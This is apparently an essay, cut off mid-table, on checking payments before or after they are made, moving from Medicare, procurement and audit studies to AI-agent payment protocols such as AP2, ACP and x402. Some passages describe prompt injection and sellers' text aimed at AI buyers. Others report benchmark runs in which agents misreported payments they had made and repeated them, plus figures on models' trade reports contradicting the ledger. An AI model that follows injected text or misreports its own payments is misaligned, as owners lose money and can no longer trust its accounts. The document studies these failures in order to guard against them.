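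Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is poor or escapes a lawsuit. They consider negligence law, under which a firm pays only if a court finds it careless, but the firm can't be sure how much care the court will require.

An earlier version by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) models the firm's choice of how much care to take. The firm minimises *C*(*x*) + *A*(*x*)·*R*(*x*), where *x* is its level of care, *C*(*x*) the cost of that care, *A*(*x*) the expected harm, and *R*(*x*) the probability that a court would find the care inadequate. More care reduces both the expected harm and the chance of having to pay for it.

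If the firm has a good idea of what the court will require, a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of losing, so it takes more care than is worthwhile for society. If it has very little idea, extra care barely changes that chance, and it may take too little care because it expects to escape paying for some of the harm. A minimum standard helps in the second case but makes matters worse if the firm was already too careful. Where a minimum standard and liability are both useful, Kolstad and colleagues show that the minimum should generally be below the best level of care, because uncertain liability leads firms to take more care than the minimum requires. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needs a mild additional assumption.

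Mistakes by courts can also discourage useful activity. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits may keep good firms out of a market. They suggest that complying with a standard set in advance should sometimes protect a firm from all liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Shavell disagrees with complete protection because a court that examines a few accidents can look into many more details than an inspector who has to visit everyone.

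For payments, these models support requiring every bank to run a few cheap checks, such as comparing the payee's name, and making it liable for some of the losses the checks don't prevent. Each bank can then decide which customers need closer attention. British banks have to refund most victims even when the bank wasn't careless, so the argument about uncertain courts applies to them only loosely, but Shavell's argument about differing risks still applies. Only field evidence can show how often banks would refuse legitimate payments in practice, because none of the models estimates this.

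## What happened when checks were moved before or after payment?

Medicare, the US public health insurer for older and disabled people, got much better results from checks before payment than from lawsuits when it was paying ambulance companies that could spend the money and shut down. In Pakistan, by contrast, government offices paid lower prices when they had more freedom to buy without prior approval. Audits after payment reduced waste or corruption in three countries, largely because people who took the threat of an audit seriously changed their behaviour.

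None of these studies ran the same check before some payments and after others. The checks they compare also differ in who does them and what a cheater could lose.

### Ambulances used as taxis

People whose kidneys have failed usually need dialysis, a treatment that cleans the blood, three times a week. Medicare pays for an ambulance to take them to treatment only if they can't travel safely any other way. The ambulance company earns about $272 a ride plus almost $9 a mile, so a patient who could have taken a taxi is very profitable. Medicare spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million of these rides between 2003 and 2017, according to *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025). Prosecutors accused some companies of paying patients to ride.

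Medicare used to pay ambulance bills first and leave fraud to the courts. In December 2014 it began requiring prior authorisation in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina. Ambulance companies had to send in proof of a patient's medical need and get approval before the fourth ride in 30 days. Five more states and Washington, DC, followed in January 2016.

The rule started at different times in different court districts, so the researchers could compare districts that had it with districts that didn't. They also compared districts where the government had filed its first fraud lawsuit against an ambulance company with districts where it hadn't. The table shows the average change over the following two years.

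| | Medicare payments | Rides | Companies offering rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | −68% | −60% | −25% |
| First criminal case | −19% | −24% | No clear change |
| First civil case | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The paper's text gives 68% for rides as well, but its detailed estimates imply 60%. The fall in payments after a criminal case is only weakly significant. Medicare first introduced prior authorisation in states where ambulance use was unusually high, which might have exaggerated its effect. But payments fell by about 66% in the second group of states, compared with 70% in the first.

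Medicare approved 35% of requests for ambulance rides in the first year, and between 57% and 66% in later years. Some of the refusals may have been mistakes. Eliason and colleagues couldn't see the individual requests, so they checked whether patients missed more dialysis or went into hospital more often. Dialysis attendance barely changed, and the data rule out a fall of 0.6% or more. Hospital admissions didn't rise. The patients who still travelled by ambulance were sicker than earlier riders, which suggests that the rule mostly stopped people who didn't need an ambulance.

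The evidence on deaths is less precise. Among patients who had taken at least 100 rides before the rule, the best estimate is a very slight fall in the monthly death rate, but the 95% confidence interval includes an increase of about 25%.

Medicare's chief actuary expected prior authorisation to cost about $29 million a year to run nationwide, after a more expensive first year. In the first eight states alone, it reduced spending by more than $300 million in two years. A nurse usually filled in the form and a doctor signed it, and even under extreme assumptions the companies' paperwork would have cost at most 8% of the savings. Prior authorisation may work less well where medical need is harder to document. Eliason and colleagues cite research in which other administrative hurdles in health care led doctors to turn patients away, or raised billing costs without reducing spending.

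### Why the lawsuits did so little

The researchers estimate that about 1,150 companies may have provided fraudulent rides between 2007 and 2014. Only 28 faced criminal cases and 44 faced civil ones. In the 27 cases where the researchers could find out what was collected, the government had recovered about half of what it was owed. In 11 of those cases, it had recovered less than a fifth.

A typical accused company had received about $5.4 million from Medicare. Given the small chance of a lawsuit and the poor record of recovery, a fraudulent company could expect to pay back about $72,000, or just over 1% of that. In the cost formula's hypothetical example, detection after payment would have to recover about 75% of all the money lost to match a check before payment.

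Criminal cases worked better than civil ones, probably because the threat of prison deters owners even when their companies have no money to pay a fine. Payments to indicted companies fell almost to zero, while companies facing civil cases mostly carried on. The indicted companies' lost business explains only about 15% of the fall in their districts. The rest came from other companies, presumably because they feared prosecution.

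Lawsuits were possible everywhere throughout the study, so these results measure the effect of an actual lawsuit beyond that of the existing threat. They don't show how well prior authorisation would work if nobody ever went to prison for forging the documents.

### Fewer approvals in Pakistan

The economists Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat tested the opposite change with the government of Punjab, Pakistan. Government offices there buy everyday goods such as paper and printer toner. An accountant from a separate office has to approve each purchase before the government pays, and can ask for more documents or leave the bill until later in the year.

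The experiment, published in 2021, covered 600 purchasing officers. Some received more freedom, including a cash float they could spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents accountants could demand. Others received bonuses for buying well, some received both, and the rest carried on as before. Extra freedom alone lowered prices by about 9%, with no loss of quality. The effect was larger where the accountant tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Suppliers who expect to wait months for payment have good reason to charge more or sell to someone else.

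The cost formula counted only the harm from refusing a good payment, but in Punjab the check also made approved purchases more expensive. On $10,000 of stationery, a 9% saving is $900, so the old approval process would have been worthwhile only if it prevented at least $900 more in theft or waste.

*Autonomy*, the researchers' own VoxDev summary, concludes that pre-audit is probably doing more harm than good in many places. It recommends giving officials more freedom and rigorously auditing their purchases afterwards.

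This isn't evidence against every prior check. The experiment kept pre-audit and changed several things at once, so either the float or the list of documents may have mattered more. Printer paper is also easy to price, so an auditor can spot an inflated bill a year later, which would be much harder with a consultant's report. A program that approves a purchase in a second would avoid most of the delay, though not necessarily the unreasonable requests for documents.

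### Invoices that go through the tax office

A company collects value added tax (VAT) on its sales, deducts the VAT it paid on purchases, and sends the difference to the government. It can cheat by hiding sales or inventing purchases. If every invoice is electronic and the tax office gets a copy, officials can compare the seller's figures with the buyer's.

There are two main ways to check invoices around the time of sale. Under clearance, the seller submits the invoice to the tax office, or to a company acting for it, which must accept the invoice before it becomes valid. Under fast reporting, the invoice is valid as soon as the seller issues it, and the tax office gets the data minutes or days later. Officials can then find a false invoice quickly, but the buyer may already have paid it.

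Peru made electronic invoices compulsory in stages from 2014. The system automatically passes billing information between companies and the tax authority, according to the IMF's *Electronic invoicing reform in Peru paying off*. Because companies had to join at different times, *Digitalization to improve tax compliance* (Bellon, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2022) could estimate the effect of joining. Reported sales, purchases and VAT liabilities rose by more than 5% in the first year. The increase was concentrated among small companies and in industries where tax evasion had been more common.

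Suppose a company reports $100,000 of sales and $60,000 of purchases. If both rise by 5%, the amount on which it owes tax rises from $40,000 to $42,000. But the government doesn't necessarily keep all the extra tax. Bellon, Chang and colleagues' *Digitalization to Improve Tax Compliance* (2019), an earlier version of the study, found that weaknesses in Peru's VAT refund system limited the gains in tax collection.

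Peru's results are good evidence for electronic invoicing but weak evidence for clearance. Peru moved to clearance only after compulsory electronic invoicing had started, according to *IMF Study Demonstrates Peru E-invoicing Works for Business and Government*, a blog post from Sovos, which sells tax software. Much of the improvement may have come from companies knowing that the tax office had their data, or from cheaper invoicing, rather than from refused invoices.

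Fast reporting also achieves little if nobody uses the data. Rwanda has companies record their sales on electronic billing machines. The International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD) reports that officials only later set up automated checks to compare each machine's total with the sales the company declares for income tax. Until then, the tax office had the records but relied on someone choosing to check them.

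Like the invoice programs described earlier, clearance also can't tell whether the supplier delivered the chairs.

### Audits that people expected

An audit can prevent a bad payment if the person making the payment expects to be audited. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested this on more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. Government auditors normally examined about 4% of such projects, but officials in some villages learned that an audit was certain.

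To measure the theft, engineers took samples of the finished roads and estimated what they should have cost. The difference between that estimate and the official cost was the "missing" spending. Certain audits reduced it by eight percentage points, or $800 on a $10,000 road, which was more than the audits cost.

Other villages encouraged residents to take part in monitoring. This reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, which were a much bigger problem because materials made up three-quarters of spending. Olken suggests that residents may have left checking materials to each other. A labourer notices if his own wages are short, but has little reason to count truckloads of gravel for the benefit of the whole village.

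Roads are easy to audit because the evidence stays in the ground. The ambulance companies left less evidence, and prosecutors had to prove that a patient could have travelled some other way, sometimes using video of a supposedly bedridden person walking.

Brazil used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit for their use of federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) covers 2,241 audits of 1,949 municipalities, according to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* Because some municipalities were drawn more than once, the researchers could compare them with municipalities being audited for the first time. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely.

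This is an 8% fall in corruption itself, so it isn't comparable with Olken's eight percentage points of total spending. It also measures only corruption that auditors could find, and some officials may have learned to hide it better. Avis and colleagues used a model of politicians' choices to explain why audits helped, and they attribute most of the effect to fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. The lottery shows that audits reduced corruption, but this explanation depends on the model.

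### Medicare's hospital audits

Medicare had a more expensive problem with hospitals. It paid a fixed amount for most admissions, however short, so a hospital could make a large profit by admitting someone for a night even if they could safely have gone home. In 2011 Medicare told private audit firms to start looking for unnecessary stays it had already paid for. The firms reclaimed the money and kept between 9% and 12.5% of it. At the programme's peak, they examined 4% of all admissions.

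Each audit firm had its own region, and some audited much more aggressively than others. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, compared hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of a regional boundary. If a hospital's audit rate was one percentage point higher in 2011, its Medicare admissions were 1.9% lower by 2012. The difference lasted after the firms cut back their audits.

The next table shows what that extra percentage point was worth per hospital by 2015. Its two columns differ because Medicare later offered to return 68% of the reclaimed money to hospitals that dropped their appeals.

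| | Medicare returns 68% | Medicare keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare's cost of auditing | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Money reclaimed | $232,000 | $721,000 |
| Savings from admissions that never happened | $1.85 million | $1.85 million |
| Total savings | $2.08 million | $2.57 million |
| Savings per dollar of auditing | $24 | $29 |

Deterrence accounts for 89% of the savings in the first case, the figure Shi emphasises, and about 72% in the second. Medicare's own evaluations counted only the reclaimed money, so they missed most of the benefit. Counting only that money reduces the return in the first case from $24 to about $2.60.

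Hospitals also spent between $178 and $218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved, or about $450,000 per hospital for the extra percentage point. That is roughly five times what Medicare spent. With these costs included, each dollar spent on the audits saved Medicare about $4 or $5, which is still a good return but far below $24.

Most of the hospitals' extra costs came in the first year, partly because some hospitals bought software that compares a patient's records with the insurer's rules before admission. Medicare's late check had therefore led hospitals to add an early one. Checking early is easier for a hospital than for Medicare because the patient is in the building and a doctor can ask another question.

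A second comparison tested whether patients suffered. From 2013, auditors could no longer challenge a stay as unnecessary if it lasted past two midnights, counting from the patient's arrival in the emergency department. A patient who arrived at 12:30 a.m. had to stay almost a day longer to reach the second midnight than one who arrived at 11:30 p.m., so the later patient's stay was more likely to be audited. Florida hospitals began admitting fewer patients who arrived after midnight. Those in the middle range of severity were up to 25% less likely to be admitted, but no more likely to return within 30 days. Return visits are an imperfect measure of harm, because the data didn't include deaths after patients left.

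Of the manual reviews in 2011, 57% found no error, and another 6% found that Medicare had paid too little. The reviews didn't delay anyone's treatment, but hospitals complained and Medicare paused the programme to look into the complaints. Auditing had fallen sharply by 2015. The estimate that the audits saved $9.28 billion over five years relies on the strong assumption that results from hospitals near the boundaries apply to hospitals everywhere.

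### How employees react

If employees resent preventive controls for taking away their choices, they might work less carefully on everything the controls don't cover. *The Effects of Preventive and Detective Controls on Employee Performance and Motivation* (Christ, Emett and colleagues, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment on this possibility.

Two members of that team later worked on *The effects of different types of internal controls on self-control* (Allen, Heninger and colleagues, 2019), which compared preventive controls with detective controls that gave feedback either immediately or after a delay. Across three experiments with 462 participants, the type of control made no significant difference to people's self-control or ethical judgements. A small effect could still exist, and a short laboratory session can't reproduce years of working under controls that block purchases.

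How an employer introduces a restriction may matter more. In the game described in *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives*, restrictions reduced people's motivation less if they applied to everyone from the start than if someone imposed them on one person. But the players in charge were less willing to use general rules. On this evidence, a spending limit for the whole office should cause less resentment than a limit for one employee, though the game did not involve handling invoices.

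### Why the results differ

The clearest difference is whether the recipient of the money will still be there to audit later. Hospitals had reason to change their admissions because they can't escape an auditor by closing and reopening under another name, as many ambulance companies could. This is what Shavell's theory of liability would predict, and it supports concentrating prior checks on new suppliers.

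The share of bad payments also matters, as the cost formula implies. Medicare refused 65% of the first ambulance requests, so a large number of those refusals were probably right, even if many were wrong. Medicare also didn't have to review every ride, because one approval covered a patient's repeated trips for a limited time. Regular riders made about 20 one-way trips a month. In Punjab, the accountants dealt with purchases one by one and didn't pay the higher prices their delays caused.

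Timing also determines what a checker can know. A doctor can describe a patient's condition before the ambulance arrives, but engineers have to wait until a road is built to sample it. When evidence appears only later, an announced audit may be the best prevention available.

In the ambulance and procurement studies, people did the prior checks by reading documents, so the results provide little evidence about a program that refuses a payment within a second. The ambulance study covers two years after the rule began in each district, which may be too short for fraudsters to learn which documents get approved, and it can't show how many moved to a different kind of Medicare fraud. The checks also applied only to people and organisations run by people, who could worry about prison, a lost contract or an audit next year. Deterrence produced most of the savings from the hospital audits, and these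 studies provide no evidence that it would work on an AI agent, although it might work on the company that runs one.

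## How do AI agents pay, and what is checked first?

Most payment systems designed for AI agents still end in an ordinary card payment. Before the card's issuer decides as usual whether to approve the payment, other companies may check that the agent is genuine, that its owner agreed to the purchase, and that the price is within a limit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers all three checks, while its main alternatives cover some of them and leave the rest to the companies that use them.

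### What agents were buying in late 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), agents can pay with a user's card without seeing its details, and every purchase requires a security check. The agent shops, then the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves each payment with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

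Agents account for very little of what people spend. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents, according to *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026). Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, expected agent transactions to remain "very small" relative to the company's whole business through 2027. In *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (PYMNTS, 2026), he distinguished using AI to choose products, which was already common enough for Visa to notice, from letting it pay.

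In July, Mastercard cited research estimating that agents were involved in 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and 0.2% of their value. If that is right, the average purchase involving an agent is worth about half as much as the average online purchase. But an agent can be involved in a purchase that a person completes, so the share that agents pay for by themselves is probably smaller.

Announcements don't reliably show how much people use AI payment services. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners live in October 2026 and expected to double that number within months, but a live partner may have hardly any customers. OpenAI's earlier service, Instant Checkout, let people buy things inside ChatGPT. According to Lumar's *ACP*, only about 30 merchants ever went live, and OpenAI discontinued the service in March 2026 after about five months.

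Agents also have trouble getting shops to accept their payments. In *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026), Lev Brodsky of the payment company FinteqHub gives the example of a purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, with none of the usual signs of a person using the website. This is normal behaviour for an agent, but a fraud program may well refuse the purchase. Pogorelec (2026) warns in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that shops' fraud filters may block ChatGPT Wallet purchases for similar reasons, and some retailers ban agents altogether. Proof of an agent's identity could therefore reduce false refusals as well as fraud.

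### Buying a pair of shoes through AP2

PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* lists American Express, Mastercard and PayPal among the more than 60 firms that supported AP2's launch in 2025. The protocol started with three mandates, for the user's request, the cart and the payment. The current version, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and from whom, and a payment mandate covers how much it may pay. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for its login standards, is now developing the protocol further.

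In a worked example from the AP2 documentation, an agent buys limited-edition gold sneakers for $199. Suppose the user wants the agent to buy them without asking again.

The agent tells the user what it thinks they want, then drafts the mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen whose software doesn't use a language model. The user reads the limits there and approves them, with a fingerprint for instance. In the example, the agent may buy one pair of that exact shoe in one size, from one named shop, for at most $200. The mandates expire after an hour. They also specify the agent's public key, which others can use to check its signatures, so a thief who copied the mandates couldn't use them without the matching private key.

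These mandates are "open" because nobody has chosen a final cart yet. The agent goes to the shop, fills a cart and asks to check out. The shop signs a record of the cart, including the price and the 30-day return policy. The agent then signs two "closed" mandates, one for this cart and one for this payment. Both contain a hash of the shop's record, a short code calculated from the record's contents. If anyone changes the item or the price, the hash no longer matches, so the agent can't get approval for one cart and pay for another.

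Several companies then check the purchase.

| Who checks | What they check | What happens if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Credential provider, which supplies the payment details (a digital wallet, for example) | The signatures, that $199 is within the $200 limit, and that the user allowed this shop | It issues a payment token, a substitute for the card number that works only for this purchase |
| Shop | That the hash matches its latest cart, and that the shoe, the quantity and the shop match the user's limits | It starts the payment |
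| Shop's payment processor | That the token belongs to this cart | It sends the payment on for the issuer's normal authorisation |

The card network may check the payment mandate too. The shop and its processor finally return signed receipts.

The credential provider would have refused to issue a token if the price had risen to $205, and the shop would have rejected the cart if the agent had chosen blue shoes. A shop that can't tell whether a cart meets the user's conditions can ask for the user to come back and approve it in person.

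All these checks have to run in ordinary code, even if the company doing them also uses an AI agent. AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message gives an agent instructions its owner never wrote, so they treat the agent as a possible attacker. An injected instruction might lead the agent to try to buy a $5,000 watch, but the agent couldn't get a token to pay for it.

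### How much does a mandate prove?

AP2 allows a mandate to be signed either by the user or by the company that provides the agent, once the user has approved the limits. The worked example uses such a company's key. When the company signs, the shop has to trust its assurance that the user agreed. A dishonest company, or someone who stole its key, could presumably sign mandates that no user had seen.

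AP2 also allows one company to do several or all of these jobs. For example, a technology company could supply the agent, the approval screen and the wallet. This would be convenient for customers, but it would remove much of the separation of duties, because the company would be checking requests from its own agent.

The limits are only as useful as the details the user provides. A mandate for office chairs can list the acceptable product numbers and the quantity, but the shop's program can't test whether a chair is comfortable. If the user wants comfortable chairs, someone has to list which products qualify before the agent starts, or approve the final cart.

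A payment mandate can also cover repeated purchases. A user might allow one payment a month for a year, with a total budget of $1,000. The companies checking the mandate have to keep a running total to enforce the budget, because each transaction can look acceptable while the total is far too high, as happened at Knight Capital.

For a mandate meant for a single purchase, AP2 relies more on the agent's side. The agent may sign for a second cart only if it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected, and its language model must not be able to tamper with these receipts. The credential provider, network and processor may refuse overlapping requests but don't have to. Requiring at least one of them to refuse them would be safer, because the designers already treat the agent as a possible attacker.

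Mandates add less when the user is present to approve the final cart. According to the specification, an ordinary online checkout can often be used instead in that case. The signed records may still help in a dispute, because they show what the user approved and what the shop offered. Under AP2, the card networks' rules still determine who pays for a mistake.

The shop and the agent's platform must also both support AP2 before any of this happens. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related standard for connecting agents to shops, a shop lists its support in a public file. In the August 2026 version, UCP activates the mandates only if the agent's platform supports them too.

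### OpenAI and Stripe's payment tokens

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, uses a limited payment token instead of a signed mandate. Stripe dates the latest specification to 17 April 2026, and Lumar found in mid-November that it was still current. Checkout.com, another payment company, describes its implementation in *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. The AI platform sends the card details, a spending allowance, the billing address and fraud risk information. It receives a token that can be used only once and within those limits.

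If an agent is buying $80 shoes, the platform can request a token for $80, and the payment company can refuse the charge if the shop tries to take $90. The token doesn't prove that the user wanted the shoes, so the shop relies on the platform to have asked the user.

ACP also provides weaker proof of which agent is calling. xpay's *ACP* explains that an agent presents an access token, usually issued by the AI platform or the shop. The specification doesn't require the agent to sign each request, so the platform must find its own way to prove that a request came from the agent it names. Someone who stole the access token might be able to impersonate the agent until the platform cancelled the token. Checkout.com does require a signature when a platform asks for a payment token, but that signature protects the connection between the platform and the payment company, not between the agent and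 the shop.

The FAQ for the Agentic Commerce Protocol says that merchants decide which AI agents to allow and can keep their existing payment processor if it is compatible.

### Visa and Mastercard

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol addresses the identity problem that ACP leaves open. The agent signs its web requests, and the shop checks the signature with the agent's public key. This helps the shop distinguish a known shopping agent from a program testing stolen cards. *Protocol Deep Dive*, a comparison of these standards, treats Visa's protocol as proof that the agent is authentic, while AP2 also records what the user authorised. A shop could sensibly use both.

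Besides using this protocol, Visa has introduced an Agent Score and an Agent Directory for sellers, along with a framework meant to make agents' transactions easier to identify and trust, according to McInerney in Visa's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in 2025, registers agents and replaces the card number with a token tied to one agent, so another agent should not be able to use a copied token. In PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026), the company's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, argues that consumers will have to gain confidence through use before they let agents pay for them. Mastercard has an interest in consumers gaining that confidence, but he is probably right that they are cautious, given the small numbers so far.

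With both systems, the card's issuer can still refuse the payment, and the customer can still dispute it afterwards. A dispute may be harder to judge if the customer authorised the agent but didn't want what it bought.

### Stablecoin payments between programs

x402, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, is for programs that pay other programs in stablecoins. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, gives access to data services as a typical use. An agent asks a server for a weather forecast, and the server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment and asks again, and the server sends the forecast once it has confirmed that the payment is good. At one cent each, 1,000 forecasts would cost $10. Card fees would make such small separate payments impractical.

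The basic check confirms that the signature is valid and that the wallet holds enough money. It doesn't establish who owns the wallet or whether the owner wanted the forecast. The simplest safeguard is to keep little money in the wallet, with no automatic top-ups. Wallet software can add other limits. AP2's documentation includes a sample that combines AP2 mandates with x402.

A count of x402 payments would be a poor measure of real purchases because developers also send payments to test their own programs, and on a blockchain these can look exactly like customer payments.

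The next table compares the five systems.

| | What proves the agent's identity | What proves the user's consent | Who enforces limits | Does a person confirm? | Can the payment be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | A signature that matches the key in the mandate | A mandate signed by the user or the agent's provider | Credential provider, shop and sometimes the card network | Yes, either the final cart or the limits in advance | Depends on the payment method |
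| ACP | An access token; the platform handles any further proof | The platform's own record | The company that issues the payment token | Depends on the platform | Usually, through a refund or card dispute |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | A signature on the agent's web requests | Mostly left to other systems | Card network and issuer | Depends on the agent | Usually, through a refund or card dispute |
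| Mastercard Agent Pay | Registration and a token tied to the agent | The user's approval when setting up the agent or paying | Card network and issuer | Depends on the agent and the user's settings | Usually, through a refund or card dispute |
| x402 | Control of the wallet's key, which needn't reveal the owner | Nothing beyond access to the wallet | The wallet's owner or its software | Not necessarily | Only if the recipient sends the money back |

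AP2 payments could become harder to reverse than the reversal column shows. AP2's first version focused on cards, but its designers also plan to support instant bank transfers, which are much harder to recover. For those transfers, the same mandate would have to prevent mistakes that a card dispute might have corrected.

### Paying invoices that someone has already approved

Businesses may adopt agent payments sooner than shoppers do. Visa expects automatic invoice payments to be among the first applications to reach significant commercial use. It is running a live pilot with BILL, which provides software for paying bills, and Billtrust, which helps suppliers collect payment.

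In the process Daly describes, a buyer approves an invoice and an AI agent starts the payment. Billtrust uses the Trusted Agent Protocol to confirm that the agent is genuine, and then BILL completes the payment. The agent takes over sending the money, but the buyer still decides whether to pay.

This is a cautious way to start, but confirming that the agent is genuine won't stop it from paying a duplicate invoice that a manager has approved twice. The company still needs to run its usual invoice checks before the agent pays.

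### Execute, ask a person, or deny

Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, has tested a system that gives the agent more discretion. Its partner was Hyundai Card, a South Korean credit card company that keeps euros in a Kinexys account in Frankfurt. Hyundai Card's agent monitored the balance and could request a currency exchange when the account needed more euros.

Hyundai Card wrote and signed a mandate in advance. When Hyundai Card's agent made a request, Kinexys verified the agent's identity and authority and compared the request with the mandate. An AI agent at Kinexys could then carry out the trade, pass it to a person, or deny it.

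Suppose the mandate allowed trades of up to €1 million and required a person to review those between €1 million and €5 million. (The real limits aren't public.) A request for €400,000 would go through at once, one for €3 million would wait for a person, and one for €50 million would be rejected. Human review is useful because many unusual requests are legitimate. It takes time, but it avoids both refusing a good trade and automatically accepting a bad one.

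The test differs from AP2, which requires ordinary code to check a request against a mandate. Wee Kee Toh of Kinexys told Daly that in the test, an AI agent acts on the result. It is therefore unclear how much of the decision depends on fixed rules. If a language model decides which requests need a person, it could make mistakes that comparing two numbers would avoid.

It was also a fairly safe place to begin. One known customer dealt with one known bank, and an unnecessary trade would have left Hyundai Card with the wrong currency and probably a modest loss, but would not have sent its money to a stranger. Toh called the project a proof of concept and said later phases would explore one agent dealing with many others. The two pilots show that the checks can be connected to real payment systems, but Daly gives no figures for how many requests either pilot accepted or refused, so they don't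 show how often the checks make the right decision.

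## What do payment checks miss when the payer is an AI agent?

A payment check can confirm that an agent is genuine and a payment is within its limit. It can still let through a purchase the owner never asked for, a purchase influenced by a dishonest seller, or a payment the agent later misreports. Checks can also refuse agents that are doing what their owners want. Most measurements come from simulations in which no real money moved. They are good evidence of the kinds of mistakes agents make, but weak evidence of how much money customers lose.

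### Three payments and one receipt

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 555 customer-service and business tasks in simulated companies, including 73 payment tasks. Another language model played the customer. After each task, a program checked the agent's actions against that task's requirements, such as which actions to take, in what order, and which records to leave alone. The systems met every requirement on 64% to 84% of the tasks.

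In one recorded run, an agent made a $55 payment and then wrongly told the customer that it hadn't. The customer approved the payment again, so the agent made a second one. The customer then asked only for a receipt, and the agent paid a third time. The program accepted all three payments because its list covered the actions, the amounts and the order, but not the number of payments.

An auditor who didn't know the program's verdicts reviewed 16 runs and judged eight of them unacceptable. The program had rejected six of those and accepted two. One of the accepted runs was the one with three payments. In the other, the researchers had added a $1 transfer between two accounts whose balances weren't on the program's list. They don't count either case as a confirmed error by the program, which is fair, because it tested everything on its list.

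These cases show how a payment can be valid and still wrong, but not how often that happens. The researchers already knew the outcomes when they picked the 16 runs, and picked several to probe the program's limits. Even a random sample of this size would have been too small to estimate the rate well. If two of ten randomly chosen accepted runs were bad, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%.

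The program did catch a similar mistake by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent completed a $15.50 checkout correctly, but the customer kept asking for details the agent didn't have. The agent then falsely said it had invented the payment, and later ran the checkout again. Its actions, their order and its reply all passed the program's checks. The program caught the mistake only because the task specified that the customer should end up with 155 loyalty points, and the customer had 310. The second payment had its own transaction number, so a search for repeated numbers would have missed it.

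Simple rules worked well where they existed. In another task, a customer asked the agent to move someone else's appointment. Thirteen of the 16 systems tried, but the booking system refused all 19 attempts because the customer didn't own the appointment.

### Sellers that influence the choice

Agents choose products partly by reading text that sellers write, so a dishonest seller can try to influence their choice. The seller has little opportunity to do this if the mandate names one product and one shop, but much more if the agent can choose among shops, because a payment to any of them can be within the mandate's limits.

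*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which some agents bought for customers and others sold for restaurants or building contractors. In one experiment, some businesses used misleading descriptions, including false claims about themselves and text aimed at AI systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and some tactics often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business.

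These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may resist better. But people may keep using old or small models because they are cheap, and dishonest sellers can change their methods.

Agents can choose badly even when no one misleads them. Every model tested accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Suppose an agent with a $200 limit accepts a $195 offer when another seller was about to offer the same thing for $150. The payment passes every check, and the owner may never hear about the cheaper offer. If most agents behave this way, sellers also gain more by answering quickly than by lowering their prices.

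Agents made worse choices when they had a longer list of businesses to choose from. With 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better at its usual setting.

In these figures, customers benefit only if they get everything they asked for. Suppose a customer wants an $11 dish at a restaurant with live music, and this is worth $22 to them. The right purchase leaves them $11 better off. The same dish at a restaurant without music counts as worthless, so they lose $11 even though the payment is valid.

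Agents could still be useful buyers. When given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Even with an ordinary search, the commercial models did better than always buying from the cheapest restaurant that served the dish.

### Reports that don't match the ledger

An owner who doesn't approve each payment may rely on the agent's own report of what it did. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared such reports with the ledger. Each of 13 AI models traded ten Chinese stocks from March to June 2026, using a simulated account of 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000). Three times a day, each model could trade and then had to report what it had done and why.

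The table shows how often the researchers found problems when a model traded. It also includes GPT-6 Sol, a newer model they tested later on the same historical data.

| | Reported trade differed from the ledger | Problem with a claim about its own account | Problem with the evidence for the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 25.0% | 15.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 49.0% | 76.9% |
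| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.4% | 7.3% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0% | 0% | 69.6% |
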